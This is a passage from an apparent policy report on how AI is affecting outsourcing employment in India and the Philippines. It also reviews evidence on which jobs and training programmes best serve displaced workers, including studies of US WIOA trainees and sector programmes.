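For the next two years, 44% of firms expected AI to make no major difference to the size of their workforce, 28% expected their workforce to grow and 27% expected it to shrink. Only 11% of all firms expected a significant increase, and 10% a significant decrease.

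### Whether demand will outgrow the saving in labour

Mishra and colleagues explain their results by distinguishing profit centres, the parts of a firm that earn revenue, from cost centres such as personnel, legal and customer support. When AI raises productivity, they argue, firms first cut staff in cost centres and keep staffing steady in profit centres. Prices then fall, customers buy more, and profit centres start to hire. In the long run the market grows enough to raise employment in both.

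Exporters are vulnerable because of the kind of work they sell. A developer at an Indian software firm works in that firm's profit centre, but a BPO firm makes its profit by running its clients' payroll, accounts and customer support, which are the clients' cost centres. By the researchers' reasoning, clients cut these first, so their argument is more reassuring for software exporters than for the people who answer calls or process invoices.

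The argument also depends on customers responding strongly to lower prices, because employment grows only if the elasticity of demand is above 1. After a price cut of 25–40%, clients have to buy 33–67% more work to restore the supplier's revenue. K Krithivasan, the chief executive of TCS, said that new work had so far made up for the lost revenue. The largest firms have grown 1–3%, so total spending has roughly held steady while prices fell. An elasticity close to 1 would produce that result and leave employment about the same.

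This is a rough inference, since other things were changing too. Nomura lists an uncertain world economy, high energy prices and weak discretionary spending among the problems of FY27, and all three would hold down orders whatever AI costs. New AI projects, however, increase orders. The safest reading is that demand has been strong enough to prevent a collapse but too weak to bring back the hiring of earlier years.

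The survey can't test the argument because it didn't collect headcounts and recorded only the direction of most changes, not their size. A firm that cut its graduate intake from 1,000 to 950 gave the same answer as one that cut it to zero. The claim that total employment kept growing comes mainly from India's labour force survey, in which employment in computer programming, consultancy and related work rose from 3.8 million in 2021–22 to 5.2 million in 2023–24. That period ended before most of the contract changes of 2025 and 2026, and the interviews took place before firms had reported their FY26 results.

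Mishra and colleagues offer one piece of financial evidence against the idea that firms are earning more with less labour. Among roughly 750 Indian IT companies, wages rose from 37% of revenue in FY21 to 49% in FY25. Pay rose sharply in the hiring boom after the pandemic, though, so the ratio reflects more than staff numbers. The researchers also think their survey underestimates job creation, since it could not reach firms that don't exist yet. But they say their conclusions would need revisiting if the use of generative AI expanded dramatically, and AI coding agents have improved a great deal since January 2026.

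### Comparing more and less exposed firms

Comparing firms' headcounts avoids some of the problems of a survey. *The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock* follows 13 listed Indian IT firms from FY10 to FY25. The researcher gave each firm an exposure score by averaging the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues across its business lines, so a firm that does a lot of back-office work and routine coding scores higher than one that designs engineering products.

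Headcount at the firms with high exposure had been growing by 8.3% a year, but growth slowed to 3.1% after 2022. At engineering research firms with low exposure, growth stayed near 7.7%. In a firm of 1,000 people with 13% annual turnover, such a slowdown cuts hiring by about a quarter, from 213 to 161 people a year, even though the firm is still growing.

This raw difference could reflect more than AI. For example, the exposed firms may have over-hired during the pandemic. The study therefore also uses difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change at more exposed firms with the change at less exposed ones, allowing for each firm's normal level of hiring and for events that affected every firm in a given year. With this method, the estimated effect on hiring after 2022 almost disappears. A firm one standard deviation more exposed than another had net hiring about 0.4 percentage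 points a year lower and revenue per worker about 8% higher, but neither estimate is precise enough to rule out zero.

When the researcher used only the better-quality records, the estimated effect on hiring grew tenfold to about 3.9 percentage points and became statistically significant, so the result depends heavily on which records are included. Some of the headcounts are themselves estimates, and with only 13 firms, a decision at one or two of them can change the result. The earlier wave of cloud computing and machine learning in 2015–16 showed no such effect, which gives some support to the idea that language models were different. The researcher interprets the findings as AI helping workers rather than replacing them, but the estimates are too imprecise to support either view. The data also end in March 2025, before the TCS layoffs.

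Job adverts give a wider view than data from 13 firms. Policy Circle's *India’s outsourcing industry threatened by AI boom* cites an October 2025 World Bank report on South Asia, which found that after ChatGPT's release, job listings fell by about 20% in the occupations most exposed to AI and least dependent on human judgement. Fewer adverts don't necessarily mean fewer jobs, because employers may also advertise less when fewer people leave.

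Copestake, Marczinek and colleagues (2023) studied vacancies posted on India's largest jobs website from 2010 to 2019, comparing establishments with more and less exposure to new AI inventions. Establishments whose demand for AI skills grew advertised fewer other jobs and offered lower pay for them. The effect was strongest in managerial and professional work. According to slides by Stapleton (2023), one of the researchers, a 1% rise in the growth rate of AI vacancies lowered growth in an establishment's other vacancies by 3.6 percentage points. AI then meant machine learning and prediction, so the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to generative AI. But the finding weakens the assumption that Indian firms that hire AI specialists will also need more of their other workers.

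### Two scenarios for 2031

NITI Aayog has published the best-known projections of India's technology jobs, prepared with Boston Consulting Group and Nasscom and with advice from executives at IBM, Teleperformance, Infosys, Tech Mahindra and LTIMindtree. These companies know the industry well, and some would benefit from public spending on training. The figures again include workers outside the exporting firms.

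| Workforce | 2023 | 2031, low scenario | 2031, high scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 7.5–8 million | 6 million | 10 million |
| Customer service | 2–2.5 million | 1.8 million | 3.1 million |

In the low scenario, India carries on as before and is hurt by higher productivity, AI-based competitors in client countries, and political and economic instability. In the high scenario, new uses of AI, new kinds of jobs and more capability centres outweigh these losses. NITI Aayog presents the difference as a national choice and proposes a talent mission to bring about the high scenario.

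The technology figures are based on two growth rates. NITI Aayog expects IT services revenue to grow by 3–9% a year, depending on how much new business India wins, and the price per full-time worker to grow by 5–8% a year. The number of workers is revenue divided by this price, so jobs grow only if revenue grows faster than the price.

If the workforce starts at 7.75 million in 2023 and the price per worker rises 6% a year, revenue growth of 3% a year leaves about 6.2 million jobs in 2031, and growth of 9% produces about 9.7 million. Those figures are close to the published scenarios, so the assumption about revenue growth explains nearly all of the gap of 4 million jobs between them. If revenue grows 6% a year, the workforce stays the same size. Combining the ranges for revenue growth and growth in the price per worker gives between 5.3 million and 10.5 million jobs.

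Recent growth does not favour the high scenario. The five largest firms are growing at 2–4% a year, close to the bottom of NITI Aayog's range, while Nasscom's estimate for the whole industry in FY26 was 6.1%. Training could help firms win AI projects, but it can't do much about a recession in America or clients building their own AI systems. Planners should therefore treat the 10 million as a target that depends on foreign demand, and prepare for a flat or shrinking workforce.

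AI systems that speak on the phone take customer-service calls away from human agents, but live translation and software that changes a speaker's accent let Indian agents take calls that companies used to answer at home or in nearby countries. NITI Aayog reports that large customer-service firms have already moved some of this work to India. Those gains would come partly at the expense of other exporters, probably including the Philippines.

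### The Philippines

The Philippine industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and earned $40 billion, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Contact centres and business process work made up 1.68 million of those jobs, or nearly nine in ten. Some of that is office work rather than calls, but the country still depends far more on customer support than India does.

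The number of contact-centre and business process workers in the Philippines rose by about 4% in 2025, or 60,000 people. *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) cites the same growth from the contact-centre association, which credits AI with helping the sector. Foreign firms are still opening offices. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) lists a Concentrix site in Quezon City that should create 4,000 jobs, and Omega Healthcare's plans to double its Philippine staff from 2,500 to 5,000.

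The industry has nevertheless become less hopeful about jobs. In 2022 its trade body, IBPAP, aimed for 2.5 million workers and $59 billion in revenue by 2028. In July 2026 it cut the projection to between 1.85 and 2.14 million workers, with the low end below the 2025 figure. The new revenue range is $43.3–50.5 billion (Quiambao 2026, *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift*). IBPAP's president, Jack Madrid, called the change a "shift from capacity to capability", meaning that the industry would rely on more value from each worker instead of more workers.

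The projections don't show that shift. Revenue per worker was about $21,000 in 2025 and would be about $23,400 at the low end of the new range and $23,600 at the high end. The old target also implied $23,600. IBPAP has cut its revenue and jobs forecasts by similar proportions, so it now expects a smaller industry than it planned in 2022, with about the same revenue per worker.

J.C. Punongbayan, the University of the Philippines economist who wrote the Straits Times article, thinks the old target was too ambitious. Reaching 2.5 million jobs would have needed growth of 9.6% a year, but the industry grew by 3.7% in 2025. The top of the new range needs about 4%. He concludes that the downgrade does not by itself prove that AI has damaged employment, and that seems right. But the forecasts for 2026 suggest that job growth is beginning to lag behind revenue growth. According to Ammachchi, revenue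 is forecast to grow by 5.3% and employment by 3.6%. In 2023, revenue grew by 9.2% and employment by 8.2%.

Philippine industry headcounts may also include workers who have a job in name only. Employers there rarely announce layoffs. They can legally put staff on "floating status" instead, which suspends their work for up to six months without ending their employment. Ammachchi reports that about 400 Wipro employees in Cebu were in this position in late 2025, officially because of poor performance. Former employees of the American firm TTEC say that it did the same to at least 1,500 people after the telephone company Verizon ended its contract. These are allegations from workers and unions, and a lost contract may have nothing to do with AI. But planners who want an early warning of job losses should count suspended staff separately.

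Evidence on how AI changes support work is consistent with either growth or decline in employment. Punongbayan cites 2025 research in which AI assistance raised the number of problems agents resolved per hour by 15%, with the largest gains among less experienced agents. If the number of problems stayed the same, a centre could manage with 13% fewer agents. Employment rose instead, so either clients sent more work or few centres had yet achieved such gains. The research covered tools that help human agents, and a system that handles the whole call would reduce the need for agents much more.

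The Philippines could also lose jobs because of US politics. The bipartisan Keep Call Centers in America Bill and proposals from the US Federal Communications Commission would discourage companies from sending calls abroad. Clients may postpone expansion before any rule takes effect. In headcount figures, these losses would look the same as losses from automation, but they would need a different remedy because better training can't overcome a legal restriction.

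### How the type of work changes the risk

The difference between the two countries comes partly from what they sell. The table lists the main types of exported work, and its judgements about extra orders are rough.

| Type of work | Would lower prices bring many more orders? | Signs so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building and modernising software | Probably, because clients have old systems to replace | Large price cuts, but continuing demand for developers |
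| Manual testing, routine maintenance and IT support | Less likely | Layoffs exceed replacement hiring among experienced staff |
| Data entry and back-office processing | Hardly, because volumes follow the client's own business | The work that Indian firms most often name as disappearing |
| Customer calls | Some, if clients offer longer hours or more languages | Philippine jobs grew by 4% in 2025, but the 2028 target is much lower |
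| Engineering and product research | Probably | Net hiring near 7.7% a year up to FY25 |
| Installing and running AI systems | This is new demand | About a tenth of the Indian sector's business |

Work on AI systems is the main source of growth for the Indian firms. Nomura expects it to rise from about 10% of their business to 15–20% by the end of FY28. According to Webindia123's *AI adoption to sustain demand for Indian IT services firms* (2026), the brokerage Systematix argues that large companies will still need outside help to prepare data, connect systems and keep AI tools running. Systematix sees a particular opening for forward-deployed engineers, who work closely with a client to adapt AI tools to its business. But AI developers are entering the same market. Anthropic, for example, has backing from the investment firm Blackstone for a company that installs Anthropic's models at mid-sized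 businesses.

This growth won't necessarily help the people whose work is disappearing. A developer who has maintained a bank's software for years already knows the systems that an AI tool has to connect to. A support agent who has followed a script needs much more training to do that connecting work, and few BPO firms have such jobs to offer. Punongbayan suggests that Filipino workers could move into complex customer support, financial analysis, healthcare administration and the supervision of automated processes. These jobs are closer to what agents already do, but they require judgement and knowledge of the field, and no one has yet shown how many there will be.

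Call centre workers can also get less warning than software workers. A large Indian software firm runs many projects, so it can shrink slowly by hiring less and move people between clients. A call centre may depend on one client for hundreds of jobs, and when that client leaves, all of those agents need other work at once.

Staff who work directly for a foreign company are also at risk. The Star describes an Indian woman who spent nearly five years in Dublin helping new customers of an American financial software firm. The firm did not renew her contract in 2026 as it moved money into AI. Her case suggests that when a task is easy to automate, jobs in high-cost countries such as Ireland can be as vulnerable as those in low-cost ones. In India, Nomura expects some multinationals to sell their capability centres to IT services firms over the next 12 to 24 months. The staff would then work for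 a supplier whose contract the former parent can cut.

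## Choosing the jobs to train people for

A manual tester or support agent who needs a new occupation can move into work that uses AI heavily, such as connecting AI tools to a bank's old systems, or work that AI affects little, such as nursing or repairing network equipment. Most of the evidence on which pays better comes from American public training records.

### The case for each direction

Workers can use more of what they already know if they move towards AI than if they move away from it. A tester who understands how banking software fails can use that knowledge to check code that AI wrote, but it would be of little use in a hospital ward. Occupations with high exposure to language models also tend to pay more. High exposure doesn't have to mean decline, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues found for occupations where AI mostly assists people.

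AI may later replace workers in jobs where it now helps them. Someone who spends a year learning to write routine test scripts may finish the course just as AI tools can write them unaided. Moving to a job that AI affects little lowers the risk of being displaced by AI a second time, but the worker usually starts again as a beginner, often on lower pay. Such jobs can also fill up. In Koca's (2025) model, displaced workers who switch to their next-best occupation limit their own losses but create new competition for the people already working there.

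Whether to retrain workers for jobs that are more or less exposed to AI therefore depends on two things that exposure scores don't measure: how much of their skill carries over to the new job, and whether AI will assist or replace people in that job a few years from now.

### What American trainees earned

Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, used the records of WIOA, the main US public programme for job search help and training, and of the programme it replaced. The records cover 1.67 million periods of training that ended between 2012 and 2023. The researchers matched each trainee with a similar person who had received only job search help. Both had to have left the programme in the same year, and their previous jobs had to be in the same broad occupational group and the same fifth of occupations by exposure to AI. Among those who qualified,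 the researchers picked the closest match on age, sex, education, benefits and location. They then compared the pair's pay over the next three quarters.

An occupation counted as highly exposed if it scored above the median on suitability for machine learning, a measure developed in 2017, well before ChatGPT. The table shows the results in 2010 dollars.

| Trainees | Gain per quarter over matched job seekers | Gain as a share of past pay |
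|---|---|---|
| Came from a high-exposure job | $1,466 | 13% |
| Came from a low-exposure job | $1,945 | 20% |
| Aimed at a high-exposure job | $1,039 | 9% |
| Aimed at a low-exposure job | $2,272 | 24% |

Workers from AI-exposed jobs gained $1,466 a quarter, which is a large effect for a training programme. Trainees who aimed at AI-intensive jobs gained $1,039. The paper's best-known figure, a 29% penalty for aiming at AI-intensive jobs, is the difference between these two gains, not a 29% cut in pay. The two groups also overlap, since many people from exposed jobs aimed at exposed jobs again. Trainees who aimed at high-exposure jobs gained less than half as much as those who aimed at low-exposure jobs.

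"AI-intensive" here describes jobs whose tasks a machine could do, whether or not anyone in them uses AI. The most exposed fifth of occupations includes cashiers and office clerks, and one common route in the data took paralegals into jobs as insurance claims clerks. The pay penalty is therefore better evidence against training people for other clerical jobs than against training them to build or supervise AI systems, and it doesn't show that learning to work with AI pays badly.

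Most of the gains came in the most recent years, when employers had trouble filling vacancies. Hyman and colleagues suggest that a certificate helps applicants more when firms have to consider people they would normally pass over. An earlier review of more than 200 evaluations suggested instead that training works better when jobs are scarce, so the question is open.

In a later revision, Hyman and colleagues extended the data to 2024 and 1.9 million training periods. The gain for workers from high-exposure jobs rose from about $900 a quarter before 2020 to $2,900 in 2022–2024, while workers from low-exposure jobs gained a lot throughout. The researchers attribute the rise mainly to moves into less exposed occupations and partly to more courses in skills that complement AI. The revised abstract no longer includes the $1,470 or 29% figures. For a planner in India, where IT hiring has been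 falling, the pre-2020 figure is probably the safer guide.

### Where selection may mislead

A caseworker had to approve each trainee, so the trainees were not a random sample of people who wanted training. Hyman and colleagues argue that this makes entry partly a matter of chance. But if caseworkers approved the applicants most likely to succeed, training would look better than it is. The exposed trainees and their matches earned nearly the same before training, which supports the comparison, but 30% of the exposed trainees had a job when they enrolled, compared with 20% of their matches.

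The differences between groups may be more reliable than the gains themselves. If the same bias inflates the gains of high-exposure and low-exposure workers, subtracting one group's gain from the other's removes it. This reasoning is weakest when comparing target jobs, because trainees choose them. People who enrol in a nursing course may have planned the change for years, and they might have found better work without the course.

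Only 22% of the training periods included full occupation codes, and after further restrictions the analysis covered about 108,000 periods. It left out people with no earnings, but adding them back gave almost the same gains. The follow-up lasted three quarters, which is too short to show whether someone who moved into an exposed job lost it two years later.

Earlier research is another reason for caution. In *Does Federally Funded Job Training Work?*, Andersson, Holzer and colleagues studied training under WIOA's predecessor in two states, again without assigning people at random. They found moderate gains for the adults' programme but none for displaced workers, the group a laid-off tester would belong to. Randomised trials of broad American programmes have also been disappointing.

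The trainees mostly had low incomes, earning about $40,000 a year before training. In Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?* (2025), Karen Ni, one of the four researchers, warned against generalising from them to everyone. Most workers exposed to AI may be better placed to change jobs. Brookings' *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* estimates that, of the 37.1 million Americans in the most exposed quarter of occupations, 26.5 million have an above-median capacity to change jobs and 6.1 million are poorly placed to do so.

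### What "AI retrainable" means

Hyman and colleagues estimated that 26% of occupations are "AI retrainable" using the 2017 exposure scores, and 39% using the newer scores for language models. They counted an occupation as retrainable if its trainees, on average, moved to work that was at least as exposed to AI and at least as well paid, relative to their matches.

Ni called the share surprisingly high, but some of it would be expected by chance. If training affected neither pay nor exposure, and the two were unrelated, trainees would exceed their matches on each about half the time and on both about a quarter of the time. Among occupations that were already highly exposed, only 21–23% qualified. The estimate therefore gives little reason to think that most exposed workers can move into better-paid work that is just as exposed.

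The researchers also built an AI Retrainability Index to rank the occupations that people come from. For each route from an old occupation to a new one, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Take the trainees' change in exposure and subtract the change among their matches.
2. Take the trainees' pay gain over their matches and rescale it to run from 0, for the worst route, to 1, for the best.
3. Multiply the two, divide by the number of trainees on the route, and add up the results for all the routes out of the old occupation.

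Suppose trainees on one route move 0.5 standard deviations up in exposure compared with their matches, and their rescaled pay gain is 0.6. The product is 0.3. Trainees on another route move 0.5 down in exposure but have a rescaled pay gain of 0.9, so their product is −0.45. The rescaled pay gain is never negative, so only the change in exposure decides the sign. When exposure falls, a larger pay gain makes the product more negative. The index divides by the number of trainees, so it does not favour popular routes over rare ones.

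A low score therefore means that people from an occupation tend to leave exposed work, not that they can't be retrained. Only three broad groups scored above zero: legal work, computing and mathematics, and arts and media. Office and administrative support came 22nd out of 23. Customer service representatives, the largest occupation in that group, often became truck drivers or movers. Nursing assistants who qualified as registered nurses earned much more with about the same exposure, but that move counts for almost nothing in the index.

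### Whether people left routine work

Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, asked a different question of the same American system. They started from about 23 million records of people who had taken part in WIOA programmes, mostly between 2017 and 2023, and built an index that combines pay with routine task intensity, the measure used in older studies of computerisation:

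index = 0.5 × change in pay − 0.25 × change in routine mental tasks − 0.25 × change in routine manual tasks

The researchers rescaled each part so that the index runs from −1 to 1. Someone who returns to the same occupation at the same pay scores 0. Someone whose pay rises by 0.2 on the rescaled measure, in an equally routine job, scores 0.1.

The median was 0.01 and the mean 0.05. Among people with sufficiently complete records, 27% returned to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry. Jacobs and Canedy conclude that the programme rarely moved people away from work that machines could take over, and that rising pay explained most of the good scores.

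Only about 4.5% of the people in these records received formal training, though. The rest got help such as job matching and career advice, which doesn't prepare anyone for a new occupation, so their return to familiar work is weak evidence about training. Among the people who trained, the most common new occupation was truck driving, at 16%, followed by several nursing and medical jobs.

Even for trainees, routine work changed little, and it may have increased. The paper describes their average changes of 0.02 in mental tasks and 0.06 in manual tasks as improvements. But the formula subtracts these numbers, and the published averages add up only if a positive number means more routine work. If so, trainees earned more in jobs that were slightly more routine.

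Apprentices were more likely to improve their position, with 71% having a positive score, compared with 58% of people who received no training and 59% of those on ordinary occupational courses. The share was also 71% for training that providers designed for a particular employer. However, the apprentices' typical improvement was modest, and their average change in pay was no larger than that of people without training. Employers also choose their apprentices, so some of the difference probably comes from who got in.

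The sample makes these results look better than they were. Jacobs and Canedy could only score people who had earnings after the programme, which excluded those who dropped out or found no work. They also needed each person's occupation before and after, which only about 1% of the records had. Those records probably come from places with better administration, which may also run better programmes or have more jobs. When they used industries instead of occupations, they could include far more people, and the share with positive scores dropped from roughly 60–74% to 40–55% in most states. They weighted the records to resemble all participants in age, race, income and other recorded traits, but weighting can't correct for people whose results are missing because they did badly.

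Pay was also likely to rise without any help. The trainees had been earning about half as much as the other participants, so much of the increase may be a return to their usual pay. But the index also tends to understate the gains from training, because it covers only the first year after the programme, and people who change industry often start on low pay and catch up later.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

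Hyman and colleagues found that training substantially raised exposed workers' pay. Jacobs and Canedo measured a different outcome, the kind of work people did, and found little change.

| | Hyman and colleagues | Jacobs and Canedy |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from technology | Tasks that AI could do | Routine tasks |
| People | Trainees | Mostly people who had only job search help |
| Comparison | Similar people without training | The same people before the programme |
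| Main result | Pay gain over the comparison group | Combined score for pay and type of work |

A single move can count as a success in one study and a failure in the other. A support agent who becomes a junior programmer leaves routine work, which raises her score on Jacobs and Canedy's index, but she moves into one of the occupations most exposed to AI. A support agent who becomes a truck driver on better pay lowers the retrainability index of Hyman and colleagues, although their earnings results support that kind of move. Jacobs and Canedy chose routine tasks because most of their data come from before AI could have had much effect, so their study is a guide to how the American system handled earlier computers.

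The comparison group may also explain why the trends differ. Jacobs and Canedy found that the share of people with positive scores fell from a peak of 65% in the 2020 programme year to 48% in 2023, whereas the gains in the revised paper by Hyman and colleagues were largest in 2022–2024. Prices rose quickly in those years, reducing the real value of pay for trainees and non-trainees alike. Comparing people with their own earlier pay captures this loss, whereas comparing them with similar people at the same time cancels it out.

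The studies agree that most American trainees who raised their earnings did so in trucking, health care and other jobs with little AI exposure, and that few moved up into AI work. This may not hold in India or the Philippines. In India, many of the jobs least exposed to AI are informal, with no contract and low pay. A truck-driving licence raises the earnings of many former support agents in America, but planners in Chennai or Manila would need to check local wages before assuming the same.

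### How to compare destination jobs

The planner starts by listing jobs that similar people have moved into. Good sources include personnel records, former colleagues, and job adverts that don't ask for previous experience in the role. For a manual tester, the list might include test automation engineer, business analyst for banking clients, software developer, and field technician for network equipment. The planner then estimates four things for each job.

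**Skill distance** is the share of the working week in the new job spent on tasks the worker can't yet do. A supervisor in the new job lists the tasks and the hours each takes, and the worker and a trainer mark those the worker can already do. If a test automation engineer spends 65% of the week analysing requirements, designing tests and reporting defects, which a good manual tester can already do, and 35% writing scripts and maintaining the systems that run them, the manual tester's skill distance is 35%. A greater distance means a longer and more expensive course.

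**Vacancies** means posts that would accept a newcomer. An occupation can be growing and still be closed to retrained people, because employers want experience. Growth can also differ between job titles in the same field. According to Levanon, American employment of quality-assurance testers, programmers and web developers shrank, while employment of software developers and data scientists continued to grow.

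A retraining program should compare a job's **pay** with what the worker could expect to earn after an ordinary job search, since her old salary may no longer be available. The job also has to pay enough to live on, whatever the percentage gain. *Fund What Pays* (Valand and Avins, 2026) found that the typical WIOA participant leaves training for a job that pays about 30% less than a single adult without children needs to be self-sufficient.

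**Exposure in a few years** is the hardest to estimate. A planner can start by changing every 0.5 in the task ratings from the exposure calculation to 1, which assumes that someone will build the missing software. The hypothetical support agent's score then rises from 0.65 to 0.75. For tasks rated 0, the planner can ask whether someone could specify the result in advance and check it without doing the work. Levanon uses that test to explain why translation, a skilled job, turned out to be so exposed. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) offers another check, a measure that combines what language models could do with data on how people use them. Falling pay is a poor warning sign, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms had adjusted employment and left base pay largely unchanged.

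These estimates can be combined in one formula:

expected gain = chance of getting the job × monthly pay gain × months the job lasts − cost of training

The cost includes wages the worker gives up during the course. The table applies the formula, before costs, to a tester who could expect ₹40,000 a month from an ordinary job search. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Destination | Skill distance | Chance of a job | Monthly pay | Months it lasts | Expected gain before costs |
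|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test automation engineer | 35% | 60% | ₹60,000 | 24 | ₹288,000 |
| Business analyst, banking | 45% | 40% | ₹65,000 | 48 | ₹480,000 |
| Software developer | 65% | 15% | ₹75,000 | 48 | ₹252,000 |
| Field technician | 75% | 70% | ₹42,000 | 60 | ₹84,000 |

Test automation ranks below business analysis because AI tools are already good at writing test scripts, so the job may not last. It would be the obvious choice if the planner looked only at skill distance and the chance of a job. The estimate that the job will last 24 months could easily be wrong, and test automation would match business analysis if it lasted 40. The planner can ask firms that employ test engineers whether 40 months is plausible, since they may know how much of the scripting their tools already do.

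The chance of getting a job also falls as the planner trains more people for it. The 60% chance is based on 300 openings a year and 500 applicants. If the programme adds 400 testers to those applicants, the chance drops to 33% and the expected gain to ₹160,000. A plan for 1,000 testers should therefore spread them over several jobs and limit the training places for each job according to its openings.

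Averages can hide the risk to an individual. The business analyst route fails for six out of ten testers, so a tester who supports a family may reasonably prefer the better odds of retraining as a field technician. The planner should show people these odds before they choose.

A first-line support agent has fewer jobs to train for, and they are further from her current work. Second-line support looks closest, but Indian firms have recently been cutting experienced second-line staff faster than they replace them. An agent who has handled hospital bills might move into healthcare administration, where knowing the bills matters more than following a script. An agent with a few months of scripted calls has few skills to carry over, so her chances in any skilled job depend almost entirely on the course and on whether employers will hire beginners. If every job she could train for shows a loss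 after costs, a course is the wrong use of the money, and help finding another job at her present level will probably do more for her.

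## Choosing the kind of training programme

A planner who wants to turn manual testers into business analysts for banks could buy places at a college, pay banks to train people at work, design a course with the banks, or enrol everyone in an online course. Researchers have run many randomised trials of such training, but very few covered online courses. Most people in those trials earned much less than a software tester, so the results need some adjustment before they are applied to testers.

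### What an ordinary course achieves

David Roodman, an independent researcher, and Maxim Massenkoff, an economist at Anthropic, reviewed 56 randomised American studies in *An Evidence Review of Worker Retraining*, which Anthropic published in August 2026. Offering people a place raised their employment rate by two to three percentage points and their average earnings by roughly $1,000 a year, at a cost of about $13,000 per person. At that rate, offering 1,000 places would cost $13 million and put 20 to 30 more people in work, and some of the others would earn more as a result.

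Workshift gives lower figures from the same review, about 2 points and $800. The difference may come from how long researchers followed people. *The Programs That Work Screen Out Four in Five Applicants* (2026), an article on The Stochastic Parrot, a website that uses AI to summarise documents, puts the employment gain from programmes that were mainly training at 2.8 points in the second year and 1.7 points in years three to five. A planner who cares about the long run should probably use Workshift's figures.

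The typical course lasted six months and prepared young or low-income jobseekers for jobs such as nursing aide, IT support technician or welder. The review left out apprenticeships, school vocational courses and community colleges, which is a large omission because most American adults who go back to study do so at a college. In autumn 2017 the United States had 4.5 million undergraduates aged 25 or over, while the main public programmes for adults and displaced workers had 1.6 million participants, only a minority of whom received training.

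In trials like these, some of the control group train elsewhere, so the true effect of training compared with no training is somewhat larger than $1,000.

Anthropic has an interest in the subject because its products could displace some of the workers concerned. Roodman and Massenkoff nevertheless conclude, inconveniently for an AI company, that existing programmes would probably fall short if AI displaced workers on a large scale. Anthropic's model Claude Opus extracted the details and results from the 56 studies. Occasional errors would make little difference to the averages, but a repeated one, such as taking quarterly earnings for annual ones, could shift them.

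### How long a course takes to repay its cost

Dividing $13,000 by $1,000 suggests that a course repays its cost in 13 years. The calculation is too generous, because money that arrives later is worth less. At a discount rate of 3% a year, $1,000 received in ten years is worth $744 today. The number of years to repay the cost is:

years = −ln(1 − 0.03 × cost ÷ yearly gain) ÷ ln(1.03)

With a cost of $13,000 and a gain of $1,000, the answer is 16.7 years. The table shows the results for other gains.

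| Yearly gain | Years to repay $13,000 |
|---|---|
| $1,000, steady | 17 |
| $800, steady | 23 |
| $1,000, shrinking by 5% a year | Never, because the total stops at $12,500 |
| $1,000, shrinking by 10% a year | Never, because the total stops at $7,700 |
| $5,000, steady | Under 3 |

An earnings gain that starts at $1,000 a year and shrinks by more than about 4.7% annually never repays the cost. The Stochastic Parrot reports the review's estimate of lifetime earnings gains, which is $14,146 after discounting. A steady gain of $1,000 a year would take almost 19 years to reach that discounted total, so the estimate must assume that gains last a long time.

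The 17-year estimate could also be too long. Workshift describes the $13,000 as the cost per participant, but the $1,000 is the gain per person offered a place. If only three-quarters of those people take part, the gain per participant is about $1,330, and the course repays its cost in 12 years.

Tax receipts change who bears the cost, but they don't shorten the payback, because the $1,000 already includes the tax on it. If 35 cents of every extra dollar goes to the government in taxes and lower benefit payments, and the gain lasts 30 years, the government gets back about $6,900 of its $13,000. This fits Anthropic's statement that the government recovers more than half. Its net cost is about $6,100, and the trainee gets $650 a year, worth $12,700 in all. That may be a reasonable use of public money, but an employer or a trainee who paid the $13,000 would weigh the cost differently, since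 neither collects the taxes.

For technology workers the harder problem is that AI may change the new job long before 17 years have passed. If a job lasts five years, a gain of $1,000 a year is worth about $4,600, and any course that costs more than that loses money. A planner in India can ignore the dollar amounts and use the ratio of cost to yearly gain. The ratio is 13 in the average American programme, but it has to be below about 3.7 for a course to break even if the job will last four years.

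### Whether gains fade or grow

The best-known earlier synthesis, *What Works?* by David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber (2018), combined 207 evaluations of training, job search help, wage subsidies and public jobs from many countries. On average, the programmes had effects close to zero in the first year after people finished and more positive effects two or three years later. The later gains were larger for programmes that taught skills. Gains were also larger for women and the long-term unemployed.

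Only about a fifth of those evaluations used randomised trials, and many covered European programmes that keep people out of the labour market for longer. People on a long course work less while they study, so their results are bound to look better later. The American trials mostly tested short courses, which get people into work sooner but may give them a smaller lasting advantage. The control group can then catch up as its members find work or train elsewhere. For example, trainees in Job Corps, a large residential programme for young Americans, earned more in the third and fourth years, but for most of them the gain then disappeared.

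The British review *Employment training* (What Works Growth, 2016) falls in between and describes the effects of adult training on pay and employment as positive but modest. Only 71 of the almost 1,000 evaluations and reviews it considered met its minimum standards. It would be unwise to expect the gains from a six-month course to grow over time, and a cautious planner would assume that they shrink.

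### How a sector programme works

Sector programmes train people for one growing industry, in partnership with its employers. The best have raised pay by $5,000 to $10,000 a year, according to Workshift.

1. **Screening.** Staff test applicants' reading and maths, interview them, and look for people who want to work in the industry and are likely to finish. Per Scholas, which trains people for IT jobs, and three similar programmes accept about one applicant in five, according to The Stochastic Parrot.
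2. **A curriculum shaped by employers.** The programme asks local firms what they need and teaches towards a certificate that they recognise. It changes the course when the firms' needs change.
3. **Support.** Coaches help with the problems that make people drop out, such as childcare, travel and money, and teach them how to behave in an office or an interview.
4. **Placement.** Staff who know the employers put trainees forward for particular vacancies or internships, and many stay in touch after the trainee starts work.

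Placing trainees in jobs in the target industry seems to matter a great deal. Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026), in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, used tax records covering all American adults to predict what each of about 105,000 trainees would have earned without training. They checked these predictions against 37 randomised trials and found that the method was about as accurate as the trials. Programmes that placed more people in the target industry had the largest earnings gains, which persisted even after people left their first job. This is a correlation across programmes, so it doesn't prove that placement alone produced the gains. Raj Chetty leads an organisation that invests in training programmes.

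In trials of sector programmes, Lawrence Katz and colleagues similarly found that the gains came mainly from moving people into better-paid industries and occupations, rather than from getting more people into work. A certificate that any employer in the industry accepts helps people make that move. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, summarises the trials in *Sectoral employment programs as a path to quality jobs* (2022).

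### What the trials of sector programmes found

The table compares the programmes that researchers discuss most.

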